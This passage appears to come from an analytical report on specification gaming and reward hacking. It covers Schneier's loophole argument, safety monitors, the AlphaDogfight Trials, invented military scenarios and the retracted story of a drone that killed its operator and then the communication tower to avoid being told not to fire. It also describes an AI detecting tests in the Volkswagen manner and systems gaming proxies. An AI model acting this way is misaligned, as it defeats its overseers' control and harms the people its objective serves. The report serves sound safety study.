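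He uses "bug" for mistakes in specification as well as in programming, so his vocabulary does not separate the two explanations. He instead distinguishes bugs that somebody can exploit, which security experts call vulnerabilities, from bugs that nobody can. The US tax law of 2017, for example, unintentionally raised the tax on benefits paid to the children of dead service members, and bereaved families received large surprise bills. This bug, unlike the Irish and Dutch arrangement, was not a vulnerability, because nobody could use it to pay less tax.

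This distinction clarifies one of the cases that fit both explanations. The overflow in Robert Feldt's landing simulator was a harmless bug until a search for high scores made it a vulnerability. The code had not changed, so counting coding errors would not have revealed the danger.

The comparison with tax lawyers works less well. A client benefits when a lawyer finds a loophole, but the boat's circling was no use to the people who had set its objective. Eurisko's fleets are closer to the lawyer's work because they won Lenat his tournament. Schneier distinguishes an AI instructed to find loopholes from one that exploits them inadvertently, and he considers the second more dangerous because nobody may notice. Yet he also predicts that AI hacks will serve the powerful people who control the systems, which fits the first kind much better. An official who reads about "AI hackers" may think mainly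 of attackers and pay for network defenses, which would not have helped with the vacuum.

*Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity* (2021), Schneier's shorter version for general readers, attributes reward hacking to AI's lack of the context, norms and values that people share. This explains the vacuum's behavior better than talk of attackers does, because a person told to stop hitting the furniture knows that the furniture matters and the sensor doesn't.

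### Goals that nobody can finish writing

Schneier compares an AI system to a genie that grants wishes literally, and claims that "there is no way to outsmart the genie" because any goal that people write down leaves something out. People fill such gaps with common sense and goodwill. If you ask a friend for coffee, the friend will not bring a pound of raw beans or snatch a cup from a stranger, although you never ruled out either.

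The coffee example shows that instructions are incomplete, but not that every gap matters or that an optimizer will find the ones that do. Schneier also cites the mathematician Kurt Gödel, who he says proved that all mathematical systems are either incomplete or inconsistent. Schneier believes this is true of systems in general. But Gödel's theorem is about statements that formal systems capable of expressing arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove, so we can't infer from it whether a scoring rule has a loophole. For a small enough task, such as tic-tac-toe on nine squares, a programmer can check every possible game for loopholes. Schneier's long experience with software and his examples from tax law support his claim much better than the theorem does.

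Schneier is not very worried about obvious exploits. If a car spins in circles, programmers will see it in testing and change the goal, and the behavior will probably never reach a road. He worries about subtle exploits, as Rudner and Toner did later that year. His example is Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and switched on the pollution controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to forty times the permitted nitrogen oxides. People devised that trick, but Schneier argues that an AI system told to maximize performance and pass the test could find it without any concept of cheating. Programmers can now forbid this trick, but they can't forbid tricks they haven't thought of.

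Scientists at West Virginia University exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating by measuring the cars on the road, where the software did not detect a test. Anyone who buys AI would also benefit from a second measurement, which helps most if it differs from the one the system had to satisfy.

Since Schneier expects loopholes to keep appearing, his main remedy is to close them faster. He notes that software companies patch their products continually, while a correction to the tax code can take years. He suggests that legislators or journalists could run an AI system over a draft law to find its loopholes before the vote. Designers of reward functions could similarly train an agent on a proposed reward and watch what it does, but someone would still have to recognize the result as a loophole. Schneier presented his argument at the RSA Conference, a security industry meeting, in May 2021, and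 the summary in *Talks* (2021) states that "Human speed 'patching' approaches must change".

In 2021 Schneier called a world full of AI hackers "primarily tomorrow's problem". *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), traces a progression from simple exploits such as the boat's to deliberate cheating and then to coordinated autonomous cyberattacks. MIRI finds that more capable models hack their rewards in more sophisticated ways, but that results are mixed on whether they do so more often. The finding on sophistication supports Schneier's expectation that better AI would find better loopholes, but a buyer cannot infer that each new model will misbehave more often than the last.

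### What weapons engineers check a system against

The US military has a standard, MIL-STD-882E, for deciding whether a weapon is safe enough. Engineers who follow it list the hazards of a system, judge how severe and how likely each one is, reduce the risks where they can, and ask an official to accept what remains. *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022), written at the Naval Postgraduate School for the Navy's aviation developers, examines how far such methods work for AI.

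Safety engineers distinguish verification from validation. In verification, they compare a system's behavior with its specification, the description of what it should do. In validation, they check whether the specification matches what people want. For example, if an elevator's specification requires the doors to stay open for five seconds, an engineer can verify that with a stopwatch. To validate the specification, the engineer would check whether five seconds is long enough for somebody in a wheelchair.

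Machine learning makes both tasks harder because nobody writes down what the system should do in each situation. Developers choose data and a training objective, and training produces the behavior. Without an explicit specification, Kroll and Berzins ask, "what does one validate or verify against?" The objective function is a poor substitute because it requires only that the behavior score well. They add that the behavior may have unintended aspects, citing "Concrete Problems in AI Safety."

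Their terms, verification and validation, separate the proxy and bug explanations better than DeepMind's heading "specification" did. The boat earned plenty of points, so it would pass verification against its score, but the score would fail validation because it did not measure how well the boat raced. Feldt had specified low mechanical stress, but an overflow made his simulator compute the stress wrongly, and careful verification of the simulator could have caught it.

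Kroll and Berzins report more progress on verifying AI systems than on validating them, and they call the problem of checking whether AI models match the real world "poorly studied". If they are right, officials can expect engineers to have better methods for Feldt's problem than for the boat's.

They are also skeptical about repairing one failure at a time. In ordinary software, an engineer can often correct the case that went wrong. Many machine learning systems give probabilistic outputs, so engineers have to judge them by how often they are right and cannot fix individual cases in the same way. Patching a reward has a similar drawback, because engineers must retrain the system, which may change its behavior in situations that had caused no trouble.

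### A safety monitor for a learning machine

In their short section on reinforcement learning, Kroll and Berzins observe that such systems tend to do well in open, unpredictable environments but offer no meaningful guarantee of safety. They describe a remedy that leaves the reward unchanged. Engineers prove which actions are safe in a given situation, and a monitor blocks all others while the system runs. The system can still maximize its reward within those limits.

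A robot vehicle approaching a barrier makes a simple invented example. If it travels at speed *v* and its brakes can slow it by *b* meters per second every second, it needs this distance to stop:

d = v² / 2b

At 20 meters per second with *b* equal to 5, the stopping distance is 40 meters. Whatever the vehicle has learned about barriers, the monitor lets it keep its speed only if it will still have room to stop when it makes its next decision, and otherwise applies the brakes.

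But the proof depends on the value of *b*. If rain halves the braking force, the vehicle needs 80 meters to stop, and a monitor that assumes 40 will let it crash. The mathematics is still correct, but the value of *b* it uses is for a drier road. For this reason Kroll and Berzins consider validation difficult even for a system with a formally verified monitor.

A monitor also enforces only the rules that somebody has thought of. If a monitor had prevented collisions in CoastRunners, the boat would have kept circling without hitting anything. A rule against going the wrong way might have stopped the circling, but an engineer would first have had to see that direction mattered. A monitor is still worth having because it can prevent the worst harm from a bad objective that nobody has discovered yet.

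### A doubtful tank and a real hospital

The Naval Postgraduate School report includes none of the stock laboratory stories. The closest is a story about an early AI system meant to distinguish Soviet tanks from others. Most of the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken at night and the others in better light, so the system learned to recognize the lighting. The story involves no loophole in a reward. Kroll and Berzins use it to illustrate biased data and, more careful about its origins than many people who repeat such stories, call it "likely apocryphal".

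They also describe a real case that fits the proxy explanation better. Researchers trained models on past patients' outcomes to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit. One model predicted that patients with asthma were at low risk, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Asthma patients had done well in the data because the hospitals had a policy of admitting them immediately, and some hospitals had put them straight into critical care.

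The model learned, without any arithmetic error, how patients fared after treatment, but the doctors needed to know how patients would fare if they were sent home. Debugging could not have fixed this mismatch. Kroll and Berzins note that the researchers could not have found it from the model or the data alone, and that they found it by consulting people who knew medicine. The case is related to specification gaming, but it involves a prediction rather than an agent seeking reward. It may be more instructive than the boat example for an officer who reviews military AI, because the wrong answer looked like a medical finding.

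### Controlled environments and backup systems

Kroll and Berzins conclude that AI is currently most likely to be safe in controlled environments, where engineers can describe in advance the situations it will face. Schneier gives a reason for caution, observing that most examples of reward hacking come from simulations because a machine can search for loopholes only where people have specified the rules and the feedback. He thinks the ambiguity of sports and politics protects them for now.

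The two reports mostly cover different failures, so the disagreement between them is smaller than it looks. A controlled environment reduces the risk that a system will encounter something unfamiliar and respond badly. Specification gaming can happen in familiar conditions, as it did with the boat and the tic-tac-toe program. A Navy program that followed the advice would be safer overall, but its staff would still have to check the objective.

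Kroll and Berzins also recommend surrounding an AI component with failure detectors and with backup systems that take over when it fails. This is standard practice in safety engineering, but the detector has to measure something other than the score. For example, a detector that tracked the boat's progress around the course would have sounded an alarm on the first lap.

They doubt that human supervision is enough, though CNAS's 2018 primer had relied on human supervisors to step in when a system failed. In 2009 a Washington Metro train hit a stopped train and nine people died. An alarm had warned dispatchers that a faulty circuit at that spot would fail to detect a train, but they received about 8,000 such alarms a week. A supervisor who has to notice one suspicious success among thousands of routine ones has a task at least as hard as those dispatchers had.

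### Simulated dogfights

Military researchers also train agents in simulators, where the agents could find exploits like those Karl Sims saw. The best-known example of such training is the AlphaDogfight Trials, which DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, held to test whether AI agents could learn basic fighter maneuvers. According to *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulation and the opposing agents. Eight teams took part (DARPA, 2020), and the winning agent then fought a human pilot.

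Heron Systems' agent, Falco, won. In Aviation Week's *DARPA*, Heron's Ben Bell explains how it beat Lockheed Martin's agent. The two aircraft often flew nose to nose, and each did damage while it held the other inside a one-degree cone in front of its simulated gun. Falco won many of these exchanges by holding its aim for fractions of a second when its opponent could not.

Bell describes this as skill, and it may well be. But it would be a simulator exploit if the simulated gun were more reliable than a real one, or if flying head-on at an enemy were less risky in the simulation than in the air. The score does not show which it was, because good flying and an exploit would both win.

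Heron trained Falco for about five weeks, through billions of dogfights against a league of 102 agents. Even one billion fights in five weeks is about 330 a second, so people could have watched only a tiny fraction of them. The agents had different reward structures and ways of controlling the aircraft, which should have made it harder for Falco to succeed by exploiting one opponent's habits. But if all the agents flew in the same simulator, its errors affected all of them, and fighting each other would not necessarily have exposed those errors.

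Real flight is a better test, because a trick that depends on a simulator error should stop working in the air. DARPA's program moved from simulation toward real aircraft after the trials. *Training Environment for High Performance* (2025), which draws lessons from that program, notes that the teams preparing for flight had worked with fixed observations, actions, tasks and training methods. It says such constraints could become a bigger problem as agents face real sensors, varied missions and uncooperative enemies. Flight tests help less with a bad proxy, because an agent rewarded too much for damaging the enemy and too little for staying alive will take foolish risks in a real aircraft too.

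The RAND Corporation, a research organization that does much work for the US military, addressed the reward more directly in a 2020 study of automated mission planning. In *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues warn that reward functions can drastically change an AI system's behavior "in often unexpected ways", and advise designers to make sure these functions capture risk and intent accurately. This is the proxy explanation of specification gaming. For example, a planner rewarded only for destroying targets gets no reward for bringing aircraft home.

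Zhang and colleagues also recommend balancing a simulation's speed against its accuracy. Designers cannot choose a simulator for accuracy alone, because learning by trial and error takes many trials. But a faster simulator usually leaves out more of the world, and a search might exploit any omission. Designing the reward well therefore does not make up for neglecting the simulator, or vice versa.

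### Accepting "imperfect alignment"

Engineers do this work while officials press them to hurry. Kroll and Berzins cite the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on AI, which argues that the military must adopt AI to keep its competitive advantage. They reply that adopting fragile or misbehaving AI could erode that advantage. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 favored speed and included the remark about accepting "imperfect alignment" that CNAS discussed two months later.

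Accepting risk is normal in weapons work, and MIL-STD-882E exists partly to ensure that officials know what risks they are accepting. But someone first has to identify the hazard and judge how likely it is. Specification gaming makes that judgment harder because a high test score may be a result of the gaming.

The word "imperfect" may also suggest that a small error in the objective causes only a small error in behavior. The boat is a counterexample, because OpenAI considered the score a reasonable measure of racing, yet the agent did not race at all.

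The strategy can still suit some uses, but no single tolerance for imperfect alignment suits both memos and weapons. If an AI system drafts a poor memo, somebody can correct it, and delaying the system for further testing might do more harm than the mistake. Kroll and Berzins point out that mistakes with lethal force cannot be corrected afterwards, so people need correspondingly more confidence before the system acts.

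The Pentagon's AI principles include a more useful idea, traceability. Kroll and Berzins take it to mean that reviewers should be able to examine the decisions that shaped a system as well as its outputs. For a system that learns from reward, this could include a record of who chose the proxy, what goal it stood for and what it left out.

They are less impressed by the AI risk-management frameworks that agencies were writing in 2022, which they describe as mostly hypotheses about what good risk control looks like. They want evidence that such frameworks help people find failures. An agency could gather this evidence by giving its reviewers a system with a known loophole in its reward and counting how many notice it.

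## Invented military examples and the drone said to have killed its operator

People who run weapons programs or military networks can reasonably doubt that a boat in a video game is relevant to their work. Writers who want a closer example have had few real accidents to choose from. Arnold and Toner observed in 2021 that organizations had mostly used AI where little was at stake, such as ranking news feeds and recognizing speech. They thought it would be too late to start studying accidents once AI was everywhere, so they invented some "fictional, but plausible" ones.

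CNAS had done the same on a smaller scale in 2018, and in 2023 an Air Force colonel told a story that many people took for an account of a real test. An invented example can be much closer to the reader's work than a racing game is. But its author chooses the objective, the loophole and the machine's response, so a reader has to ask what a real system would need to know and be able to do for the story to happen.

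### A malware defense that disconnects computers

CNAS placed its example directly after the five laboratory cases in the 2018 primer. In that example, a system that defends a network against malware could learn that people are a major source of infections and lock them out, or it could take a computer offline so that no more malware could reach it.

CNAS does not describe how anyone would score this system. The obvious proxy is the number of infections, which stands in for a network that people can use safely. CNAS calls the lockout a side effect and the disconnection reward hacking, but both are shortcuts that reduce infections by stopping people from using the network, so it is hard to see why they need different names.

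The example is quite believable because the system wouldn't need any unusual abilities. It would need permission to suspend accounts and disconnect machines, which a network defender may well have, since disconnecting an infected computer is a normal precaution. It would also need to have learned, from records or by trial, that infections fall afterwards, but it could learn this without any concept of a user.

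An engineer might repair the score by subtracting points for time offline. Suppose that an infection subtracts 100 points and that an ordinary computer has a 1 percent chance of infection each day it is connected. Staying connected then loses 1 point a day on average. If the penalty for a day offline is half a point, the system scores best by disconnecting everything. If the penalty is 2 points, ordinary computers stay connected, but a press office that opens attachments from strangers all day might have a 5 percent risk. It would lose 5 points a day by staying connected, so the system would still disconnect it. To set the penalty well, somebody has to decide how many infections the press office's work is worth, which can't be determined by debugging.

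### A chip factory that melts its own machines

Arnold and Toner's scenario is longer and needs more assumptions. In it, a company called ChipCorp installs Optimizr, which uses reinforcement learning to run a computer chip factory. The old software needed exact commands, such as to speed up a particular belt when a backlog formed, but managers can give Optimizr a general goal. It runs thousands of simulations a minute, based on the plant's schematics and sensor data, and sends the best plan to the equipment over the network.

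Shortly after ChipCorp switches on Optimizr, the software sends strange instructions to the factory's six lithography machines, each worth over $100 million. The instructions trigger a mechanical flaw that nobody knew about, the machines overheat, and the company goes bankrupt. Investigators discover that the software's goal was to "minimize unplanned outages on the packaging line this quarter". Without chips to package, the packaging line would never start, so it could not have an outage.

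The proxy for steady production is the number of unplanned outages, and the shortcut is to cut off the supply of chips. This closely resembles Tom Murphy's program pausing Tetris to avoid the end of the game. An endnote cites Murphy's paper as an inspiration, along with a cyberattack that physically damaged a German steel mill. Arnold and Toner therefore combined a loophole found by a program that damaged nothing with damage caused by human attackers.

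The mechanical flaw is the hardest part to believe. Optimizr plans in simulation, so its search can find only flaws that the simulation contains. Robert Feldt's landing programs could find the arithmetic overflow because it was in the simulator that scored them. If nobody knew about the flaw in the lithography machines, a simulation would include it only if it followed from the schematics and the software calculated heat and wear in enough detail. Otherwise Optimizr triggered the flaw by chance, and the meltdown was an accident rather than a shortcut it had planned.

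Optimizr could also have kept the packaging line just as quiet by leaving the lithography machines idle, which would have been easier than melting them. Melting them has an advantage only if managers would otherwise switch them back on, and to account for that, the software would need a model of its managers as well as of the machines.

Finally, the software had to be able to send dangerous commands with nothing to block them. A safety monitor of the kind Kroll and Berzins describe could have enforced a temperature limit, although engineers who didn't know about the flaw might have set the limit too high. A version of the story with idle machines would have needed far fewer assumptions and still prompted a manager to ask what else could produce zero outages, but it would have been much less memorable.

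### Colonel Hamilton's talk and the correction

The Royal Aeronautical Society held its Future Combat Air and Space Capabilities Summit at its London headquarters on May 23 and 24, 2023. Colonel Tucker "Cinco" Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, was one of nearly 70 speakers. He was involved in flight tests of autonomous aircraft, including F-16s, so his audience had good reason to believe him when he talked about a test.

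Most people know the talk from the Society's own account, Robinson and Bridgewater (2023), *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*. Under the heading "AI – is Skynet here already?", it describes "one simulated test" in which a drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a person making the final decision. It quotes Hamilton as saying, "We were training it in simulation". According to Hamilton, the operator sometimes told the drone to spare a site, but the drone "got its points by killing that threat", so it killed the operator. He said "we" then trained the drone to lose points for killing the operator, and it destroyed the communication tower the operator used to give it orders.

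The passage was circulating by June 1, when the blogger Willison (2023) quoted it. The Air Force denied that Thursday evening that the test had happened, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI*. Its spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, told the news site Insider that the Air Force had "not conducted any such AI-drone simulations". She added that the colonel's comments had apparently been taken out of context and "were meant to be anecdotal". Navy Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023) dates her statement to June 2 and includes another sentence, which calls the story "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation".

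The Society added a notice with Hamilton's correction to its page on Friday, June 2. *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation* (Tuquero, 2023), a PolitiFact fact-check, quotes the notice. Hamilton said that he had misspoken and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. He said that the Air Force had never run it and would not need to do so to realize that "this is a plausible outcome". He also said that the Air Force had not tested any weaponized AI in this way.

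The spokesperson blamed the people who repeated the story by saying it was "taken out of context", while Hamilton blamed himself by saying he "misspoke". Both accounts could be true if Hamilton had introduced the story with words like "imagine that" and the Society's writers had left them out, but he did not claim this in his correction.

Nobody outside the Air Force confirmed the denial. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) says that Full Fact could not verify which simulations the Air Force or its partners had run, or learn where outside the military the thought experiment came from. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* suggests that the headquarters press office might not know about an obscure test at Eglin, the Florida base where Hamilton commanded an operations group. That doubt was fair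 at first, but Hamilton was the only source for the test, and after he withdrew the claim, no evidence remained that it had happened.

### Six assumptions behind the drone's attack

To check the story's logic with invented numbers, suppose the drone finds ten missile sites worth 10 points each and the operator forbids it to attack three of them.

| What the drone does | No penalty | 50 points off for killing the operator |
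|---|---|---|
| Obeys | 70 | 70 |
| Kills the operator, then destroys all ten sites | 100 | 50 |
| Destroys the tower, then destroys all ten sites | 100 | 100 |

The penalty makes obeying better than killing the operator, but attacking the tower still scores highest. The arithmetic therefore supports Hamilton, provided that whoever built the simulation made several particular choices:

1. A destroyed site earns points even if the operator never approved the attack. If only approved sites counted, the drone would gain nothing by silencing the operator.
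2. An order not to fire really stops the drone. Otherwise it could simply ignore the order.
3. The drone treats silence as permission. If it had to wait for a yes, it could not earn another point after the operator died.
4. The drone needs approval to fire at a missile site but not to fire at its operator or the tower.
5. The simulation includes the operator and the tower as objects that the drone can reach and destroy. This is an odd choice for many real drones. At the same summit, a British engineer described the new Protector drone, whose crews will work from an air base in England.
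6. The drone discovers the trick. It could attack the operator by chance during training and learn that its score rises, or it could have a model of the world detailed enough to work out where its orders come from. Hamilton's phrase "started realizing" suggests such a model, but he doesn't explain how the drone acquired it.

A careless designer could make any of these choices, but a drone that is allowed to fire at its own side without approval, and that treats a dead operator's silence as approval, has more serious design flaws than its reward function. The War Zone asked why the drone only lost points for attacking friendly forces when its designers could have made such attacks impossible, for example with geofencing, which keeps a system from acting in certain areas. It also asked whether there was a separate way to shut off the drone or its weapons.

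The attack on the tower has even less support than the attack on the operator. It makes the story memorable because it suggests that each patch leads to another exploit. Peter Krcah did see a new exploit appear when he changed the measure for his jumping creatures, but nobody trained or patched Hamilton's drone. Whoever invented the story decided what the penalty would cover, and could always leave something out or end with a penalty that worked. Giving the drone points only for approved targets would remove the reason for both attacks. One could then invent another exploit, in which the drone learns to make harmless sites look dangerous so that the operator approves more of them.

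### A design error or a fair illustration

Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, did not think the story was possible as Hamilton told it. DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn* (June 14, 2023) quotes him as saying that the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons "would have caught anything like this". The BBC's *US Air Force denies AI drone attacked operator in test* cites experts who were also very skeptical. It also reports suggestions on social media that any such test would more likely have followed a planned scenario than used a drone that was learning during the test. In that case people would have decided the outcome in advance, and the test would have been no better as evidence than a thought experiment.

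Other experts defended the story as an illustration. Emelia Probasco of CSET told DefenseScoop she was glad that people like Hamilton worried about such scenarios, and recommended "careful design and safe testing". Paul Scharre of CNAS called it a good thought experiment because systems sometimes do surprising things. But he said reinforcement learning agents rarely turn on a controller out of some higher understanding, and more often take directions literally or find hacks in their rewards. As an example, he again described the Tetris program as pausing "so that it would never lose", repeating the mistaken objective given in the 2018 primer.

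Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, argued that the thought experiment should increase confidence in the Pentagon because it showed the department thinking about safety early. That reading is generous, since by Hamilton's own account the story came from outside the military, but a senior tester did take the problem seriously enough to discuss it in public.

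The critics were mostly judging the weapon, and they have good reason to call it badly designed, since a real drone would probably have barriers that the one in the story lacked. The defenders were mostly judging the reward. A drone that earns points for every destroyed site could earn more by getting rid of the person who forbids some of the strikes. Geofencing would not remove that incentive, and it would protect only the places the designers had thought to include, which in the story did not include the tower.

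Hamilton was right that nobody needs an experiment to see that the outcome is possible. Given the six assumptions, a reader can work out that attacking the tower scores more than obeying, which refutes the claim that a penalty for harming people makes a reward safe. But "plausible" can also mean "fairly likely", and an experiment would help a great deal in judging that. The seekers in OpenAI's hide-and-seek game learned box surfing very late, and only in some versions of the environment. We can't tell from the story whether a drone would learn to attack the tower in a realistic amount of training. A researcher could safely test this in a small simulation, like the gridworld with the tomato plants, although the result would apply only to that simulation.

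Scenarios cannot show how often such failures happen, because a rate requires a count of trials, and here there were none. Arnold and Toner expected "many like them" to happen in the coming years. Some of their scenarios can support this forecast because they resemble the real incidents they were based on. For instance, they based the wildfire traffic jam on reports from California drivers whose navigation apps had sent them toward flames. The chip factory scenario supports the forecast much less, since no real optimizer had done anything comparable.

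### Later versions of the story

Shanahan told DefenseScoop that retracting a story is much harder than publishing one, though he acknowledged that several retractions came quickly. Motherboard changed both its story and the headline, according to a correction time-stamped 7:30 a.m. on June 2 in *USAF Official Says He ‘Misspoke’ About AI Drone Killing Human Operator* (2023). Willison added a note that the test had turned out to be a thought experiment.

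Other outlets made smaller changes. The War Zone put the correction in its headline and near the top but kept its original analysis, which still discusses Hamilton's "disclosure of this test". The Irish Times' *AI-controlled US military drone reportedly kills operator in test* (2023) includes the Air Force's denial, but its web address repeats the claim and its text still has Hamilton explaining what "the test shows". *Skynet goes rogue*, on the Australian defense industry site Defence Connect, presented the story as a real test in which the drone decided "it would be more efficient to remove its human operator".

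Later accounts in military news outlets did better on this point. DefenseScoop was clear throughout that no test had taken place. Stratton and Kehrt, writing for The War Horse, tell the story at some length and then report that the Air Force had never run such a scenario.

The correction establishes only that the test didn't happen. Readers also needed to know what the drone earned points for, and some versions left that out. The text of a widely shared tweet that Full Fact examined said the Air Force trained a drone to destroy missile sites, but operators sometimes told it to stop, and it then attacked them. Without the points, this sounds like a rebellion. The video Tuquero checked mentioned the points but also claimed that the drone "had a mind of its own". Tuquero rated the claim false on June 5, meaning that no such simulation had taken place. Her verdict did not cover Hamilton's view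 that the outcome was plausible.

Hamilton's original version was untrue, but it explained the objective better than some accounts of real experiments did. His listeners learned what earned points, why the operator was in the way and how the designers responded. CSET's sentence about the burning boat, by contrast, misstated what earned points. An official could therefore have understood specification gaming better from Hamilton's story than from CSET's description of a real experiment, but the story would have badly misled them about what the Air Force had done.

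Shanahan hoped the Air Force would let Hamilton explain himself to defense reporters. When DefenseScoop asked for an interview, the Air Force replied only that it had clarified his statement after "inaccurate reporting", even though Hamilton had said the mistake was his own.

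## Theory and experiments on whether repairs remove the behavior

Mathematics and controlled experiments give better evidence about whether repairs work than the invented drone story does. Researchers have tried repairing the score, the environment and the trained system, with quite different results.

### A toy boat race

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a boat starts beside a lagoon, and its designer wants it to finish the course as soon as possible. Completing a lap takes 60 seconds, earns 600 points at the finish line and ends the run. The boat can instead loop through the targets in the lagoon, which takes 6 seconds and earns 90 points each time.

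In a 60-second run, the boat has time for one lap or ten loops. The lap earns 600 points and the ten loops earn 900, so a boat that maximizes points will loop instead of racing. If the designer adds a 400-point bonus for finishing, the lap earns 1,000 points and the same boat will race.

Suppose the designer uses the repaired score in a 120-second run. Racing at once still earns 1,000, and looping until time runs out earns 1,800. But the boat scores highest by looping for 60 seconds and then racing, which earns 900 + 1,000 = 1,900. The bonus gets the boat to finish but doesn't stop it from wasting the first minute, and a test that only checked whether it crossed the line would not reveal the delay.

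The designer could instead stop the targets from reappearing, so that the loop earns points only once. This works in the short run, but in the long run the boat still makes one 6-second detour for 90 points before it races, because the score doesn't reward speed.

Another option is to keep the bonus and subtract 16 points for every second before the finish. Looping earns 15 points a second, so with the penalty it loses one point a second, and the boat races immediately. But the designer had to know about the loop to choose 16. If another part of the course had a loop worth 20 points a second, the boat could stay there for 120 seconds and earn 480 points, compared with 40 for racing.

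| Repair | Best plan in 60 seconds | Best plan in 120 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| None | Loop throughout: 900 | Loop throughout: 1,800 |
| Finish bonus of 400 | Race: 1,000 | Loop for 60 seconds, then race: 1,900 |
| Targets do not reappear | Race: 600 | Loop once, then race: 690 |
| Finish bonus, minus 16 a second | Race: 40 | Race at once: 40 |

An engineer could have worked out every number in this table beforehand, which favors the bug explanation. But the finish bonus works only for the run length the engineer assumed, and the time penalty works only against loops that yield fewer than 16 points a second. The potential-based rewards described earlier would be a better repair because they also work against loops that nobody has found, though they would not stop the boat from ramming its rivals.

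### When a proxy is safe to optimize

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when raising a proxy can never make the real result worse. They compare policies, which are rules for choosing actions. A stochastic policy may choose at random, for example by turning left 30 percent of the time. For each policy π, J₁(π) is the average total reward under the first reward function and J₂(π) the average total under the second. The two reward functions are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

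J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two reward functions are hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ improves the total for one and worsens the total for the other. In the 60-second boat race without repairs, switching from racing to looping raises the score but defeats the designer's purpose, so the score and the purpose are hackable. If no such pair of policies exists, the reward functions are unhackable.

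Their main result is very restrictive. According to the paper's abstract, two reward functions can be unhackable over all stochastic policies only if one of them is constant, meaning that every policy earns the same total. The full theorem also allows two reward functions that rank all policies identically:

unhackable ⇒ J₁ is constant, or J₂ is constant, or J₁(π) < J₁(π′) exactly when J₂(π) < J₂(π′)

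Neither possibility helps a designer much, because a system can't learn anything from a constant reward, and a proxy that ranks every policy correctly already captures everything the designer wants.

Their example of a cleaning robot helps explain why the condition is so strict. Suppose a clean attic is worth 1 to the householder, a clean bedroom 1.5 and a clean kitchen 2, while the proxy gives one point per clean room. If the robot either cleans a room or leaves it, this proxy is safe, because any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy fails, because it scores a clean attic and bedroom, together worth 2.5, above a clean kitchen.

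Even when the kitchen is worth 2, a robot that acts randomly can earn more points than another robot while producing less value. A robot that always cleans the attic and cleans the bedroom half the time earns an average of 1.5 points and produces an average value of 1.75, while a robot that cleans only the kitchen earns 1 point and produces a value of 2. Total reward, whether true or proxy, is a weighted sum of how often the system takes each action in each situation, and random policies can change those frequencies in very small steps. Unless the true and proxy rewards rank all policies the same way, or one of them is constant, some small step raises one and lowers the other.

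The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. It applies to any set of policies that includes all small variations of at least one policy. It still applies if designers consider only policies that score nearly as well as possible, or only those that act almost without randomness, because both sets include such variations.

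Designers can escape this result by limiting the system to a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true reward and any finite list with at least two policies that behave differently, there is a useful, unhackable proxy that does not rank every policy exactly as the true reward does. The proof covers the set of all deterministic policies in the finite environments they study. It does not mean that the proxy a designer has chosen is safe, as the example of the robot with the valuable kitchen shows.

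### Why the theorem does not predict cheating

A pair of reward functions is hackable if a bad switch exists. Training may never make that switch, and the loss may be small if it does, like the quarter point in the robot example. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking" and that, as of 2022, people had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice. They also concede that their definition includes harmless disagreements between reward functions. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes could in principle get a low score by solving climate change instead, but designers don't need to worry about that.

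*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition "clearly too restrictive". *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) offers a more modest guarantee. It proves that a repaired reward is unhackable for two policies, the best one under that reward and a reference policy. The first policy therefore does not score higher than the reference while doing worse in reality, but the proof does not cover any other policies.

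For an official, the theorem mainly means that a patch cannot prove that no loophole remains unless the patched reward, which is still a proxy, ranks every policy as the designer would. Skalse and colleagues recommend limiting what the system can do or how hard it optimizes, and checking the trained policy before deployment. The safety monitor that Kroll and Berzins described is one way to limit what a system can do.

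### Larger agents and worse results

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable agents exploit flawed proxies more. They wrote nine flawed proxies for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents of different sizes on these proxies and scored each agent on the true reward. The largest agents had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as the smallest.

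In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell, and in four of those it fell suddenly once the agents reached a certain size. In one traffic task, the designer wanted short commutes, but the proxy was the average speed of all cars. Smaller agents merged their car onto the highway, which slightly slowed the cars behind it, while larger agents left it stopped on the ramp. Average speed rose because the many cars on the highway no longer had to slow down, but the people on the ramp never got to work.

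This is direct evidence on the last of the five questions, whether a more capable system does better or worse. It also shows how small trials can mislead, since a designer who tested only the smaller traffic agents would have approved the proxy. The proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated in most cases, so even a measure that usually tracks the goal could fail when a more capable system optimizes it.

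Four of the nine flawed proxies did no harm. In Riverraid, larger agents flew better and improved both the proxy score and the true score. Some agents also exploited a simulator bug that held the plane still while the game continued. This let them survive without shooting, which the proxy rewarded. Fixing this bug would have been ordinary engineering work.

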